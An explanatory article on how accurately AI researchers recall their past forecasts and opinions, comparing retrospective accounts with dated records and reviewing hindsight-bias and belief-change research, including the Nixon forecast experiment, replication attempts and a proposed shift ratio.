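# How accurately AI researchers describe their own past views: checking recollections against dated writing

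## What is compared when a remembered view is checked

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often describe what they used to believe, mostly from memory, in interviews, essays and disputes with colleagues. One recalls thinking that human-level AI was fifty years off; another says he never expected a program trained to predict text to write working software. Many have also written in public for a decade or more, on blogs, forums and forecasting sites that date every entry. Readers can therefore often compare what a researcher believed in 2016 with what the same researcher now remembers believing then.

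The later statement is a *retrospective account*, in which a person says what they or other people believed at an earlier time. Examples are "I used to think X" and "in 2015 nobody in the field took this seriously". The earlier statement is a *dated record*, an expression of the view that was made at the time and is still available, such as a post, comment, forecast, bet or interview.

Readers rely heavily on researchers' accounts of their past views. Suppose a researcher says that in 2016 she expected human-level AI around 2050, that the language models of the 2020s changed her mind, and that she now expects it around 2030. Readers get a rough idea of how good her judgement was in 2016. They also infer that the language models were strong evidence, because her forecast moved by twenty years. If her 2016 posts turn out to give a date of 2035, her forecast moved by only five years, and the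 language models look like much weaker evidence, at least in her case.

### Correct, reasonable, accurately described

Comparing a person's account of their past view with a dated record shows only whether they now describe the view accurately. It doesn't show whether the view was correct, or whether it was reasonable given what anybody could know then. People easily confuse these three questions.

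*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the psychological research, opens with a court case that shows the difference between being correct and being reasonable. A patient sues her physician for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. Another physician, who has a more recent X-ray on which the growth is unmistakable, testifies that his colleague should have seen it. The original reading was wrong, because there was a tumour. It was still reasonable if a competent physician could not have found the tumour on the early X-ray, and the law in many countries judges defendants only on what they could reasonably have known at the time. Neither point tells us what the defendant wrote in the patient's notes that day, or whether the defendant now remembers it correctly.

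Any combination of answers is possible. A researcher may have been wrong for good reasons and remember the mistake exactly, or have been right but remember more confidence than she had. An admission of error is no more reliable than a boast, since "I was completely wrong about this" can overstate how firmly she held the old view or how far it was from the truth. Changing her mind is not suspect in itself. Roese and Vohs point out that knowledge gained after the event is useful for present actions and future plans, but leads to error when people read it back into the past.

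Anyone who has an AI researcher's forecast for 2050 and the researcher's later description of it can check today whether the description is correct, even though nobody can score the forecast yet.

### What the forecasts are about

The easiest accounts to check are about *timelines*, meaning a person's forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level. That level is often *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Definitions vary, so two forecasts of "AGI by 2040" may refer to different events.

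Forecasters also summarise their uncertainty in different ways. The *median year* is the year by which they give a 50% chance of arrival. The *modal year* is the single most likely year. The two can be years apart, because a forecaster may think a year in the near future is the most likely and still spread most of the probability over the decades after it.

Comparing a forecaster's old modal year with his new median can exaggerate how far his view has moved. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which the decisive advances come in 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a member of the team, reported that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the project began, while 2027 remained his modal year. Some newspapers later reported that he had pushed his forecast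 back. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several of them had compared the old modal year with a newer figure of another kind, in one instance Kokotajlo's new median. It conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. By its own list, his median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030 in about nine months. If a bare year is counted as its midpoint, that is a move of roughly two and a half years, but it looks like three and a half when measured from the modal year.

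In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalled that its pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began, and that this median had moved somewhat later by publication. The launch post confirms this. Lifland also recalled that basically the whole team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the modal year. The post doesn't settle that, because it gives the other members' medians (later in the 2020s or early 2030s) but not their modes.

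Sometimes the record is in a different form from the account. For 2018, the AI Futures Project found a forecast in which Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. It converted this to a median of about 2070, marked with a "maybe" and a question mark, and noted that the milestone might arrive before AGI as the group now defines it. The 2070 median is a later inference from the dated forecast, so anyone who checks a recollection against it is partly checking against a guess.

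Two other subjects come up repeatedly. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and the usual question is how long it lasts. *Alignment difficulty* is how hard it is to make an advanced AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. People seldom give their opinions about alignment difficulty as numbers, so anyone checking a recollection must first work out what the person's words meant. The distinction between beliefs and attitudes in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) helps here: a belief is a statement about whether a proposition is true, and an attitude also contains a feeling about it. "I thought alignment would probably be solved in time" reports a belief, while "I was an optimist" may report a belief, a mood or both. An old post may contradict the remembered belief without contradicting the remembered mood,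 or the reverse.

### How an account goes wrong

The most studied error is *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to judge or remember it as more expected than it was. Roese and Vohs divide it into three levels: a distortion of memory ("I said it would happen"), a belief that no other outcome was possible ("It had to happen"), and a belief about one's own ability to foresee events ("I knew it would happen"). A dated record is direct evidence only about the first. The levels can also change in different directions. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that participants' recalled expectations shifted towards the outcome while their ratings of its foreseeability and inevitability fell. So a researcher who insists that nobody could have foreseen the latest advance may still remember her own forecast as more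 accurate than it was.

A *pull towards the present view* occurs when people who have changed their minds remember their old opinion as closer to their current one than it was. Unlike hindsight bias, it does not require an outcome, which many AI forecasts do not have yet. Schacter (2021), in *The seven sins of memory*, calls this consistency bias and says that people rewrite the past to fit what they now know, believe and feel. Wolfe and Williams take one explanation from the psychologist Michael Ross. A person asked about an old opinion starts from their present one, then applies an assumption about whether opinions of that sort tend to stay the same. If they assume stability but their opinion has changed, they reconstruct the old opinion as too close to the present one.

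The same two steps can produce *exaggerated change*. A person who is sure their views have changed a lot will reconstruct a starting point further from their present view than the real one was. Conversion stories, in which a former sceptic explains what changed their mind, are an obvious place to look for this. People can also remember their predictions as further from the outcome than they were. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* describes supporters of Kamala Harris who, a week after her defeat, remembered being more hopeful about her chances than they had been when they made their predictions before the vote. So it would be a mistake to assume the direction of an error before checking the record.

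*Wrong dating* attaches a real view to the wrong year. Psychologists call this telescoping, and *The Passage of Years* distinguishes forward telescoping, which places an event too close to the present, from backward telescoping, which places it too far in the past. People seem to remember exact dates rarely. In *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, a researcher who tested his own recall of 24 years could give the exact date for slightly over 2% of events, and he concluded that people mostly work dates out from anchor points. If a researcher's forecast has moved steadily, a dating error is hard to distinguish from a shift towards her current view. Suppose her median was 2050 in 2016 and 2040 in 2019, but she recalls that it was 2040 in 2016. She may have moved the old figure towards her current one, or she may have remembered the 2019 figure correctly and dated it three years too early.

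The last error is *crediting oneself or others with a clearer view than anyone held*. Historians of ideas have long complained of it. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, Skinner (1969) objected to scholars who search old texts for "anticipations" of later doctrines and credit the writers with a kind of clairvoyance. One of his examples is the praise of Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer, for anticipating Machiavelli. The equivalent in AI would be to present a general worry from 2010 that machines might pursue the wrong goals as a prediction of some particular fault in the chatbots of the 2020s. The quotation may be exact, but the later reader has added the precision. In a related error, which Schacter calls misattribution, a person attaches an idea to the wrong source, for instance by remembering an argument they read in a colleague's post as their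 own.

All of these errors can happen to an honest person. Kaida and Kaida (2023), in *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias*, note that psychologists have considered hindsight bias automatic and unconscious, and that it appears even when experimenters ask people to disregard what they have since learned. An error that flatters the speaker is not much stronger evidence of bad faith than any other error, because Roese and Vohs list the wish to avoid blame among the things that contribute to the bias. A mismatch between account and record therefore shows that the account is inaccurate, provided both concern the same view. A charge of deliberate misstatement needs more evidence, such as proof that the speaker had reread the old post shortly before describing it wrongly.

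### The shift ratio

Where the views are numbers, a simple fraction expresses both the direction and the size of an error:

shift ratio = (recalled value − original value) ÷ (current value − original value)

In an invented example, a researcher's median year for AGI was 2050 at the time and is 2030 now. The denominator of the fraction is the change in her view, −20 years, and the numerator depends on what she remembers.

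| Year she recalls | Calculation | Shift ratio | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 0 ÷ −20 | 0 | Accurate recall |
| 2040 | −10 ÷ −20 | 0.5 | Halfway to the present view |
| 2030 | −20 ÷ −20 | 1 | Present view in place of the past one |
| 2060 | +10 ÷ −20 | −0.5 | Exaggerated change |

The ratio can also be above 1. If she recalled forecasting 2025, it would be 1.25, because she would be remembering an earlier date than the one she forecasts now.

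The shift ratio adapts a measure that psychologists already use. In the usual experiment, as Pohl et al. (2018) describe it, participants answer a difficult numerical question, later see the correct answer, and then try to recall their original one. Kaida and Kaida measure the bias with an index from earlier work: the initial answer minus the recalled answer, divided by the initial answer minus the correct answer. In their example, a person guesses that people use 30 muscles to talk, learns that the figure is 72, and recalls having guessed 40. The index is 10 ÷ 42, or about 24%. The shift ratio replaces the correct answer with the person's current view, so it can be used for forecasts that nobody can score yet.

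Pohl et al. mention the use of control questions in experiments. Participants never see the correct answers to these questions, and their recall shows no systematic shift. A check on one researcher's memory of one number has no such control, so a ratio of 0.5 could be ordinary forgetting that happened to move the number toward the present view. The ratio can also be large when the view has barely changed, even if the error is small. In another invented case, the original median is 2032, the current one is 2030 and the recalled one is 2036. The memory is off by four years and the ratio is −2, whereas the −0.5 in the table stood for an error of ten years. Kaida and Kaida left values beyond ±100% out of their main analysis as outliers. Someone checking a single account cannot do that, and has to give the error in years alongside the ratio.

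If the view has not changed, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. But a researcher whose median was 2050 both then and now, and who recalls it as 2040, has still misremembered it by ten years.

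## Experiments on remembered forecasts

### Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow

The experiment that started this line of research concerned President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students at two Israeli universities to put a probability between 0 and 100% on each of fifteen possible outcomes of a visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to a joint space programme. The students did not know that a memory test would follow. After the visit, they were given the same list in a different order and asked to recall their original probabilities. Students who couldn't remember a figure were to give the one they would have given on the eve of the visit. Finally, they marked which outcomes they believed had happened, and they often disagreed with one another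 and with the press.

Some students took the memory test about two weeks after making their forecasts. Others took it three to six months later, according to the report, although by its own dates one group, who answered by post, waited nearly eight months.

Fischhoff and Beyth counted each student's errors towards the outcome and away from it. Among students who made more errors in one direction than the other, about three-quarters mostly remembered too high a probability for things they thought had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after the longer delay.

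The result was much weaker for things that had not happened. Only 57% of students mostly remembered too low a probability for these, which is close enough to half that it could be chance, and after the longer delay the share was 51%. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people may barely notice reports that something failed to happen. They also pointed out that either visit could have been cancelled, which would have prevented all of the outcomes. That possibility lowered the students' forecasts at the time, but they may have forgotten it afterwards. The experiment therefore gives little basis for guessing which way an AI researcher's memory will err when she recalls predicting something that didn't arrive on time.

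These percentages count people, so they don't show how far off the memories were. To measure that, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the median recalled probability at each original probability. The line was 54 + 0.37 × the original probability for outcomes that students believed had happened, and 7 + 0.63 × the original probability for outcomes they believed had not. The table shows three cases calculated from these lines, along with the shift ratio, which takes the student's current view as 100% for something that happened and 0% for something that didn't.

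| Original probability | Recalled, if it happened | Shift ratio | Recalled, if it did not | Shift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 0.50 | 26% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.45 | 39% | 0.23 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.33 | 51% | 0.27 |

A student who had given 30% to something that then happened would typically remember giving it about 65%. Bernstein et al. (2016) give the example of participants who had thought it unlikely that Nixon would meet Mao and later recalled thinking it likely. Some of the movement in the table may be ordinary forgetting, which pulls extreme figures towards the middle whether or not the event happened. For example, on the same line, an original 95% for something that did happen falls to 89%. The experiment had no control questions to show how much of the movement was due to forgetting.

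The students' original forecasts were mostly well calibrated. For example, about 60% of the outcomes they rated at 60% happened. The exception was at the bottom of the scale, where, by the students' own account, 10% of the outcomes they had rated at 0% happened, as did 16% of those they had rated at 5%. These surprises had nearly vanished from the remembered forecasts, in which hardly any outcomes rated below 30% had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth worried about what a forecaster learns from such a memory. Someone who gave an event 30% but remembers giving it 50% may resolve to prepare better for events she rates at 50%, and then be surprised again by the next event she rates at 30%.

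Some students had missed the first session and never made a forecast. The experimenters asked them what probabilities they would have given, and compared their answers with the typical forecasts of the students who had attended. For events that had happened, about two-thirds of these students tended to give probabilities higher than the typical forecasts. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows what they would have said in advance. Still, it gives little evidence that stating a forecast protects people from misjudging it later.

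### "I expected this" and "I would have expected this"

In a second kind of experiment, researchers ask people what they would have predicted, so nobody has to remember an earlier prediction. Psychologists call this the hypothetical design, and they call the Nixon experiment a memory design. In the hypothetical design, one group learns how something turned out and another does not. The experimenter tells the first group to ignore the outcome and estimate as if they were in the second. The bias is the difference between the two groups' estimates.

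Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reported three experiments on the effects of being told an outcome. In the first, people who were told an outcome rated it as more likely and changed their minds about which facts in the story were relevant, even when the reported outcome was false. In the second, they overestimated what they would have known without being told. In the third, they overestimated what other people had known.

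Hypothetical and memory designs are easy to confuse. In his essay *Hindsight bias*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, describes an experiment on an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas. Four groups of students each learned a different ending, a fifth learned none, and all five gave the probabilities they would have assigned to each ending. Yudkowsky credits this hypothetical design to Fischhoff and Beyth, but their paper tests memory of forecasts about Nixon.

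When a researcher says "I expected this" about a forecast she made at the time, she is doing what the students did in the Nixon experiment, and a dated record can show whether she is right. "I would have expected this" and "anyone could have seen it coming" belong with the hypothetical design, and the latter resembles Fischhoff's third experiment. In practice, people switch between these tasks. A researcher who has forgotten her figure will work out what it must have been, as Fischhoff and Beyth told their students to do. A researcher who says "I expected this" but never put the expectation into words is in the same position as the students who missed the first session, because she has no earlier figure to recall and may not realise it.

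The distinction also matters because recent attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The success is by Chen and colleagues (2021), who repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of d = 0.60. (d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a companion study of 608 people, in which the same team repeated a 1977 experiment on judgements of scientific results and found d = 0.40.

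Seda and colleagues (2025), in *A Preregistered Replication Study Of Fischhoff (1975)*, ran the same second experiment in Brazil with 431 people, after publicly committing to an analysis plan. They found no difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect was d = 0.12. The printed 95% interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is lopsided around 0.12 and excludes zero, so it may contain a misprint. The other failed replication in the atlas, by Pinto (2024), also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its null result in nearly the same words. The two studies may share a sample, so counting them as independent failures would be risky.

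All of these were attempts to repeat the hypothetical design. They weaken the case that people overestimate what they would have predicted about an unfamiliar war, but don't test whether people misremember forecasts they really made.

### The average effect, and what changes it

Two meta-analyses pooled the older experiments. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of r = 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which they called small. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect size of d = 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.42. The two results are close. With groups of equal size, d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²), so a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a d of about 0.35.

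If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 puts the average person who knows the outcome above roughly 65% of the people who don't. The bias is therefore noticeable across a large group but tells us little about any one person. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that possibly nobody, and at most 7–27% of people, might make a different decision because of it, depending on the task and the kind of outcome information. The true average effect may be smaller, since only 12 of the 95 studies in the later analysis were unpublished, and experiments that find an effect are easier to publish.

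Both teams found larger effects with "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge. Blank et al. describe a typical case, in which participants learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia and then remembered having been more confident about it than they were. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. Memories of AI forecasts concern real events, and few AI researchers are neutral about them, so the pooled average probably overstates their bias. This assumes that the delay is similar to the delay in the experiments, but it usually differs.

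It is less clear how familiarity with the subject affects hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity changed the size of the bias, and Roese and Vohs interpreted that analysis as showing less bias among experts. But Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

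Part of the disagreement may arise because studies use one name for different things. Roese and Vohs rank their three levels from memory distortion at the bottom, through inevitability, to foreseeability at the top. Experimenters measure memory distortion by comparing a recalled answer with the recorded one. For the other two, they ask people how much they agree with statements such as "under the given circumstances, no different outcome was possible".

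Each level has its own main causes. Memory distortion comes mostly from failures of recall and from new information merging with old. The sense of inevitability grows with how well a story explains the outcome, so even a surprising result can come to look inevitable once somebody finds a neat reason for it. The sense of foreseeability depends more on self-esteem and on how easily an explanation comes to mind. Roese and Vohs think the higher levels mainly influence the lower ones, so someone convinced that she saw an outcome coming will also tend to find it inevitable. They admit that the evidence for this arrangement is sparse.

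The distinction helps explain why some studies find less hindsight bias after bad outcomes and others find more. Roese and Vohs discuss an explanation based on control, in which people who feel responsible for a failure tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say that they knew it all along. If this holds in AI, the builders of a system that misbehaves would probably play down how foreseeable the fault was, and outside critics would probably play it up. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham took an asymmetry in their data as a sign that the bias comes mainly from how people think and only secondarily from their motives.

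### How people rebuild a forgotten figure

Suppose a forecaster gave an event a 30% chance, the event happened, and a year later someone asks her what probability she gave. If she doesn't remember, she has to reconstruct the figure, and Fischhoff and Beyth describe two ways she might do this.

She may try to return to her earlier state of mind and make the estimate again, but her knowledge has changed since then. Roese and Vohs explain that when people learn an outcome, they more easily recall facts that fit it, while facts that point elsewhere don't come to mind. When she asks herself what evidence she had at the time, she first thinks of the evidence that supports the outcome, and her new estimate might be 50%.

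Alternatively, she may start from how likely the event seems now, perhaps 80%, and adjust downwards because she knows she was less sure before. People usually stop adjusting too early, which psychologists call anchoring, so she might stop at 50% here too. Either way, her recalled estimate falls between her old view and her present one.

In experiments, a statistical model can separate this rebuilding from true recollection. Edgar Erdfelder and Axel Buchner published the best-known version in 1998. It compares recall on the usual questions with recall on control questions. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers:

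| | Recalled exactly | Wrong, towards the correct answer | Wrong, away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer never shown (100 questions) | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Answer shown (100 questions) | 36 | 44 | 20 |

These participants had four fewer exact recollections when they had seen the answer, so seeing it slightly impaired recollection itself. It had a larger effect on the direction of their errors. These split evenly when participants hadn't seen the answer, but 44 of 64 went towards it when they had. Suppose that a fraction *b* of the rebuilt answers always goes towards the correct answer and the rest still split evenly. Then *b* + (1 − *b*) ÷ 2 = 44 ÷ 64, which gives *b* = 0.375, so in this example knowing the answer steered three in eight of the rebuilt answers.

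In real data, too, reconstruction causes most of the bias. Roese and Vohs say that merging new knowledge with old contributes more to it than failed recollection does, and Gross and Bayen (2017) also give biased reconstruction the more prominent role. Both rely on the same earlier review by Erdfelder and others, so their agreement adds little support. If the review is right, it's worth finding out whether a researcher remembers the figure itself or has worked out what it must have been. The experiments give more reason to distrust "I must have been somewhere around 2045", which is worded as a reconstruction, than "I told a colleague 2045, and he laughed", which is at least presented as a recollection.

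People who reconstruct their past forecasts can also misdate them. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) in which people watched or read about a sequence of events and repeatedly estimated how it would end. Once they knew the ending, they tried to reproduce their estimates. They correctly recalled how their confidence had changed, including how fast it had grown, but placed all the changes too early. A researcher could similarly remember correctly that a series of language models had raised her expectations, but date each rise too early. The sequences in the experiment lasted less than a minute, so it is a guess that the same error occurs over years.

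### Experts recalling their own forecasts

Most of these participants had no professional interest in the questions. The nearest thing to a test on people like AI researchers comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected probability forecasts from political experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that many of them later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. So professional knowledge did not prevent these experts from misremembering real forecasts in their own field.

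Tetlock divided his experts by thinking style. "Hedgehogs" explain most things through one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and tolerate counterarguments. According to Collins, the foxes were less prone to hindsight bias. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises the book slightly differently, saying that foxes were more sensitive to the possibility that hindsight bias distorts our view of past performance. People can be alert to a bias and still show it. One hedgehog defended the bias to Tetlock as a useful way of uncluttering the mind.

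The book also covers how far the experts changed their minds. Collins reports in a second set of notes, *Expert Political judgment*, that foxes who were surprised by an event moved their beliefs about 59% as far as their own earlier odds required, and hedgehogs only 19%. These figures measure revision, which may have nothing to do with memory. But insufficient revision and faulty memory would reinforce each other, because an expert who remembers having half expected an event sees little reason to revise.

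Roese and Vohs suggest that expertise protects people from hindsight bias only where they get clear and frequent feedback. Weather forecasters and chess players get such feedback, while political experts, judges and stockbrokers mostly don't. In one of the better studies they cite, baseball players swung at simulated pitches, predicted where each ball would land, saw where it went, and then marked their original prediction from memory. Experts' memories shifted less than novices'. Forecasting when AI will match people at most work seems much more like politics than baseball, since the forecaster may wait decades for a single result. Roese and Vohs also raise the possibility that expertise reduces one level of hindsight bias and increases another. An expert may recall her forecast more accurately and still find the outcome more foreseeable than it was, because explanations come to her easily.

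### What reduces the bias

The best-supported remedy for hindsight bias, apart from looking up a written forecast, is to consider how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs call this strategy "consistently effective". In the study they describe in most detail, by Arkes and others (1988), physicians read a patient's symptoms, weighed several possible diagnoses and then learned which was correct. Some physicians also had to give a reason each diagnosis might have been correct. They showed less bias than the others, but still showed some. Roese and Vohs cite similar results from accounting, law and policy analysis, but don't give an average size for the improvement.

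Guilbault and colleagues found less encouraging results. In their pooled data, studies where experimenters tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects than other studies, while attempts to increase it worked. Both conclusions can be right, because the pooled comparison combines effective and ineffective remedies, and experimenters may have tried remedies mostly where they expected a strong bias. But the comparison gives reason to doubt that the strategy makes a large difference outside the studies that support it.

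Asking people to imagine alternative outcomes can also backfire. In several experiments, participants who had to think of ten ways things might have gone differently showed more hindsight bias than those who had to think of two. Thinking of ten is hard, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were never plausible. When experimenters led participants to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room, the effect disappeared. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives.

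Before describing an old forecast, a researcher could use the method by asking herself how progress might have stalled after 2020, and what she would now say she had expected if it had. This should make the actual course of events look less inevitable, but it won't help her recall a number she has forgotten.

Two other things make recollections more accurate, but neither is much help to someone looking back long afterwards. People remember an estimate better if they thought hard about the question when they made it, so researchers who argued for their forecasts at length should remember them better than those who answered a survey in passing. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias grows the longer people wait after an event to judge it, and suggest that people may look back most accurately a few hours after the event.

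### Students, weeks and months

Students taking the Nixon tests filled in a list of probabilities in class, had no reason to think about them again, and lost nothing by being wrong. Researchers who publish a forecast may defend it for years, and their reputations can depend on it. Repeating the forecast could help them remember the original figure, but it could equally reinforce a mistaken version, and an experiment with a single memory test cannot show which has happened. The memory tests also missed many of the students who made forecasts. Only 53% were in class for the second session, and fewer than half of those whom Fischhoff and Beyth followed up by post about the Moscow visit replied.

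The difference in delays is a bigger gap, because the longest wait in the Nixon experiment was eight months, while AI researchers routinely describe what they believed five or ten years ago. The rise from 67% to 84% suggests that recall gets worse with time, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The groups also differed in which visit they were recalling and which course they were taking, so no one can confidently extrapolate from this result to a delay of a decade.

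Nixon's visits also ended on a known date, and within days the students could say which of the fifteen possible outcomes had happened. No one can yet check forecasts of human-level AI this way, so these experiments apply to them only indirectly.

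## Experiments and long-term surveys on remembered opinions

People may misremember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Psychologists and political scientists study this error by recording people's opinions, waiting until some of those opinions have changed, and then asking people what they first answered. The error differs from hindsight bias, which depends on knowing how things turned out. A researcher who believed in 2015 that alignment would be hard still doesn't know whether she was right, so if she now misremembers that belief, the cause can't be hindsight bias but may be her present view.

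### Students argued out of a view

In an early experiment by the psychologists Bem and McConnell (1970), students wrote essays against their own position and afterwards remembered their old position as close to their new one. In 1973, Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on several social issues, including busing, the practice of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhood to achieve racial integration. A couple of weeks later, they put students who agreed about busing into small discussion groups. Each group also included a confederate of the experimenters, who argued strongly for the other side.

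The students tended to move towards the confederate's position. Wolfe and Williams report that the students' memories of their first answers were then closer to their new attitudes than to their old ones. The psychologist Jeremy Dean, in *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, adds that students who had originally favoured busing remembered opposing it. When asked, the students said the discussion had not changed their views much and had, if anything, confirmed them.

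A control group that took no part in the discussions recalled its earlier attitudes correctly, and Dean concludes that forgetting had nothing to do with the errors. The result doesn't establish this, because a control student who had completely forgotten her first answer could still get it right by giving her current opinion, which hadn't changed. Likewise, when a researcher's views haven't changed, her accurate account of what she thought ten years ago is no evidence that she remembers it.

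### Two experiments on beliefs about spanking

Goethals and Reckman studied attitudes. Wolfe and Williams tested whether the same thing happens with beliefs, using the claim that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Undergraduates disagreed about the claim, knew little of the research, and mostly had no children, so Wolfe and Williams expected their beliefs to be fairly easy to change.

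In the first experiment, students rated the claim early in the semester on a nine-point scale, from "completely disbelieve" to "completely believe". Only the 548 who answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9 were eligible, and 128 of them took part: 72 who believed the claim and 56 who did not. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read a text of about 1,900 words, randomly chosen to present the evidence either for or against their own belief. After a short break and two tests on the text, the students rated the claim again. The experimenter then took away the rating sheet and handed them another, on which they had to circle the number they had chosen at the beginning of the semester.

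The second experiment, with 117 students from a pool of 491, was nearly the same. The delay was six to ten weeks, and the students read on paper and could take notes, as they would for an exam.

The table gives the average ratings. Wolfe and Williams reversed the scale for believers, so a low number always means a strong version of the student's original belief, and a higher number means a milder version or a switch to the opposite belief. The shift ratios come from these averages, so they describe groups rather than a typical student.

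| Experiment and text | First rating | Rating after reading | First rating as recalled | Shift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 0.75 |
| 1, supporting text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 1.00 |
| 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 0.75 |
| 2, supporting text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Students who read an opposing text changed their ratings by nearly two points, and they remembered their first rating as about three-quarters of the way to the new one. The high ratios for supporting texts are much less informative because students who read those texts barely changed their beliefs, and in the second experiment the change was small enough to be chance.

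Even students who read a text on their own side became milder, probably because of how the experimenters chose them. Some people who give an extreme answer would give a milder one on another day, and a student who chose 1 or 2 has little room to misremember except towards the middle. Both effects would also have occurred among the students who read opposing texts, so 0.75 is too high.

The supporting-text groups can serve as a rough control. In the first experiment, the opposing text changed beliefs by 1.37 points more than the supporting text did, and changed recollections by 0.93 points more. The extra change in recollections was therefore 0.68 times the extra change in beliefs, and in the second experiment it was 0.62 times. So after this correction, recollections still moved more than halfway to the new belief.

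Wolfe and Williams also asked whether the opposing text distorted memory directly or only by changing the students' minds. They used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to separate the part of the text's effect on memory that came through belief change from the part that didn't. The part that came through belief change was 0.94 points in the first experiment and 0.87 in the second, nearly the whole effect. If this is right, students who read an opposing text but weren't persuaded remembered their first answer about as well as those who read a supporting one.

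That analysis has a weakness, because belief change and recall error are both measured from the same first rating. If a student carelessly ticked 1 when her real view was 3, both differences grow by two points, and they look connected even if she remembers her real view perfectly. We can be fairly confident that opposing texts made recollections worse, since students were assigned their texts at random, but less confident that changed beliefs caused all of the effect.

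Students who understood the text better were no more accurate about their earlier beliefs, whether understanding was measured by recognising its sentences, answering questions about it or listing its evidence, although students generally scored poorly on the questions. The students always rated their current belief first, so they may have simply repeated that rating for their earlier belief, but Wolfe and Williams report that varying the order of the two questions in later work made no difference.

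In *Awareness of Belief Change About Gun Control Predicts Information Seeking*, Denison (2019) found the same bias with texts about gun control. Wolfe supervised the work, so it is not a fully independent confirmation. Denison also found that students who recalled their old beliefs more accurately were more likely to keep reading about gun control when offered more articles. It is unknown whether either caused the other.

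These results cast doubt on measuring persuasion by asking people whether they were persuaded. In a well-known line of research, people read arguments on both sides of a controversy and then report that their original view has strengthened. Wolfe and Williams point out that this effect mostly appears when researchers ask people how their views have changed, and tends to disappear when researchers compare ratings from before and after the reading. An AI researcher who says that a public debate only strengthened her view is giving the same kind of self-report.

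### Party loyalties and political opinions over years

Wolfe and Williams waited at most eleven weeks. The best evidence on delays of several years comes from panel studies, in which interviewers question the same people again. *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) reviews several of these studies.

In 1980, Niemi, Katz and Newman published an analysis of Americans who had stated their party allegiance in both 1972 and 1976. About 78% gave the same allegiance both times, and 96% of these correctly said that they had not changed. Of those who had changed, 91% also said that they had not.

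These percentages show how reliable people are when they say their opinions haven't changed. The next table applies the percentages to 100 people and assumes that everyone who didn't say this said their opinions had changed.

| | Said "I haven't changed" | Said "I have changed" |
|---|---|---|
| Same allegiance in both years (78 people) | 75 | 3 |
| Different allegiance (22 people) | 20 | 2 |

Of the 95 people who said they hadn't changed, 75 (79%) were right. That is barely above the 78% of all respondents who kept their allegiance, so people saying "I've always thought this" was almost no evidence that they had. A claim to have changed was more informative, raising the chance of a real change from 22% to about 40%, but it was still wrong more often than right.

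These results may make the respondents' memories look worse than they are. Lowenthal and Loewenstein mention the political scientist Philip Converse's finding that some people's answers to certain survey questions vary almost at random. A voter with no firm allegiance might have named one party in 1972 and another in 1976 without changing her mind, and she would be right to say that her views hadn't changed. Dated records of AI views can be unreliable in the same way. Somebody who posted a median year in a comment thread in 2017 might have given a different year on another day that week.

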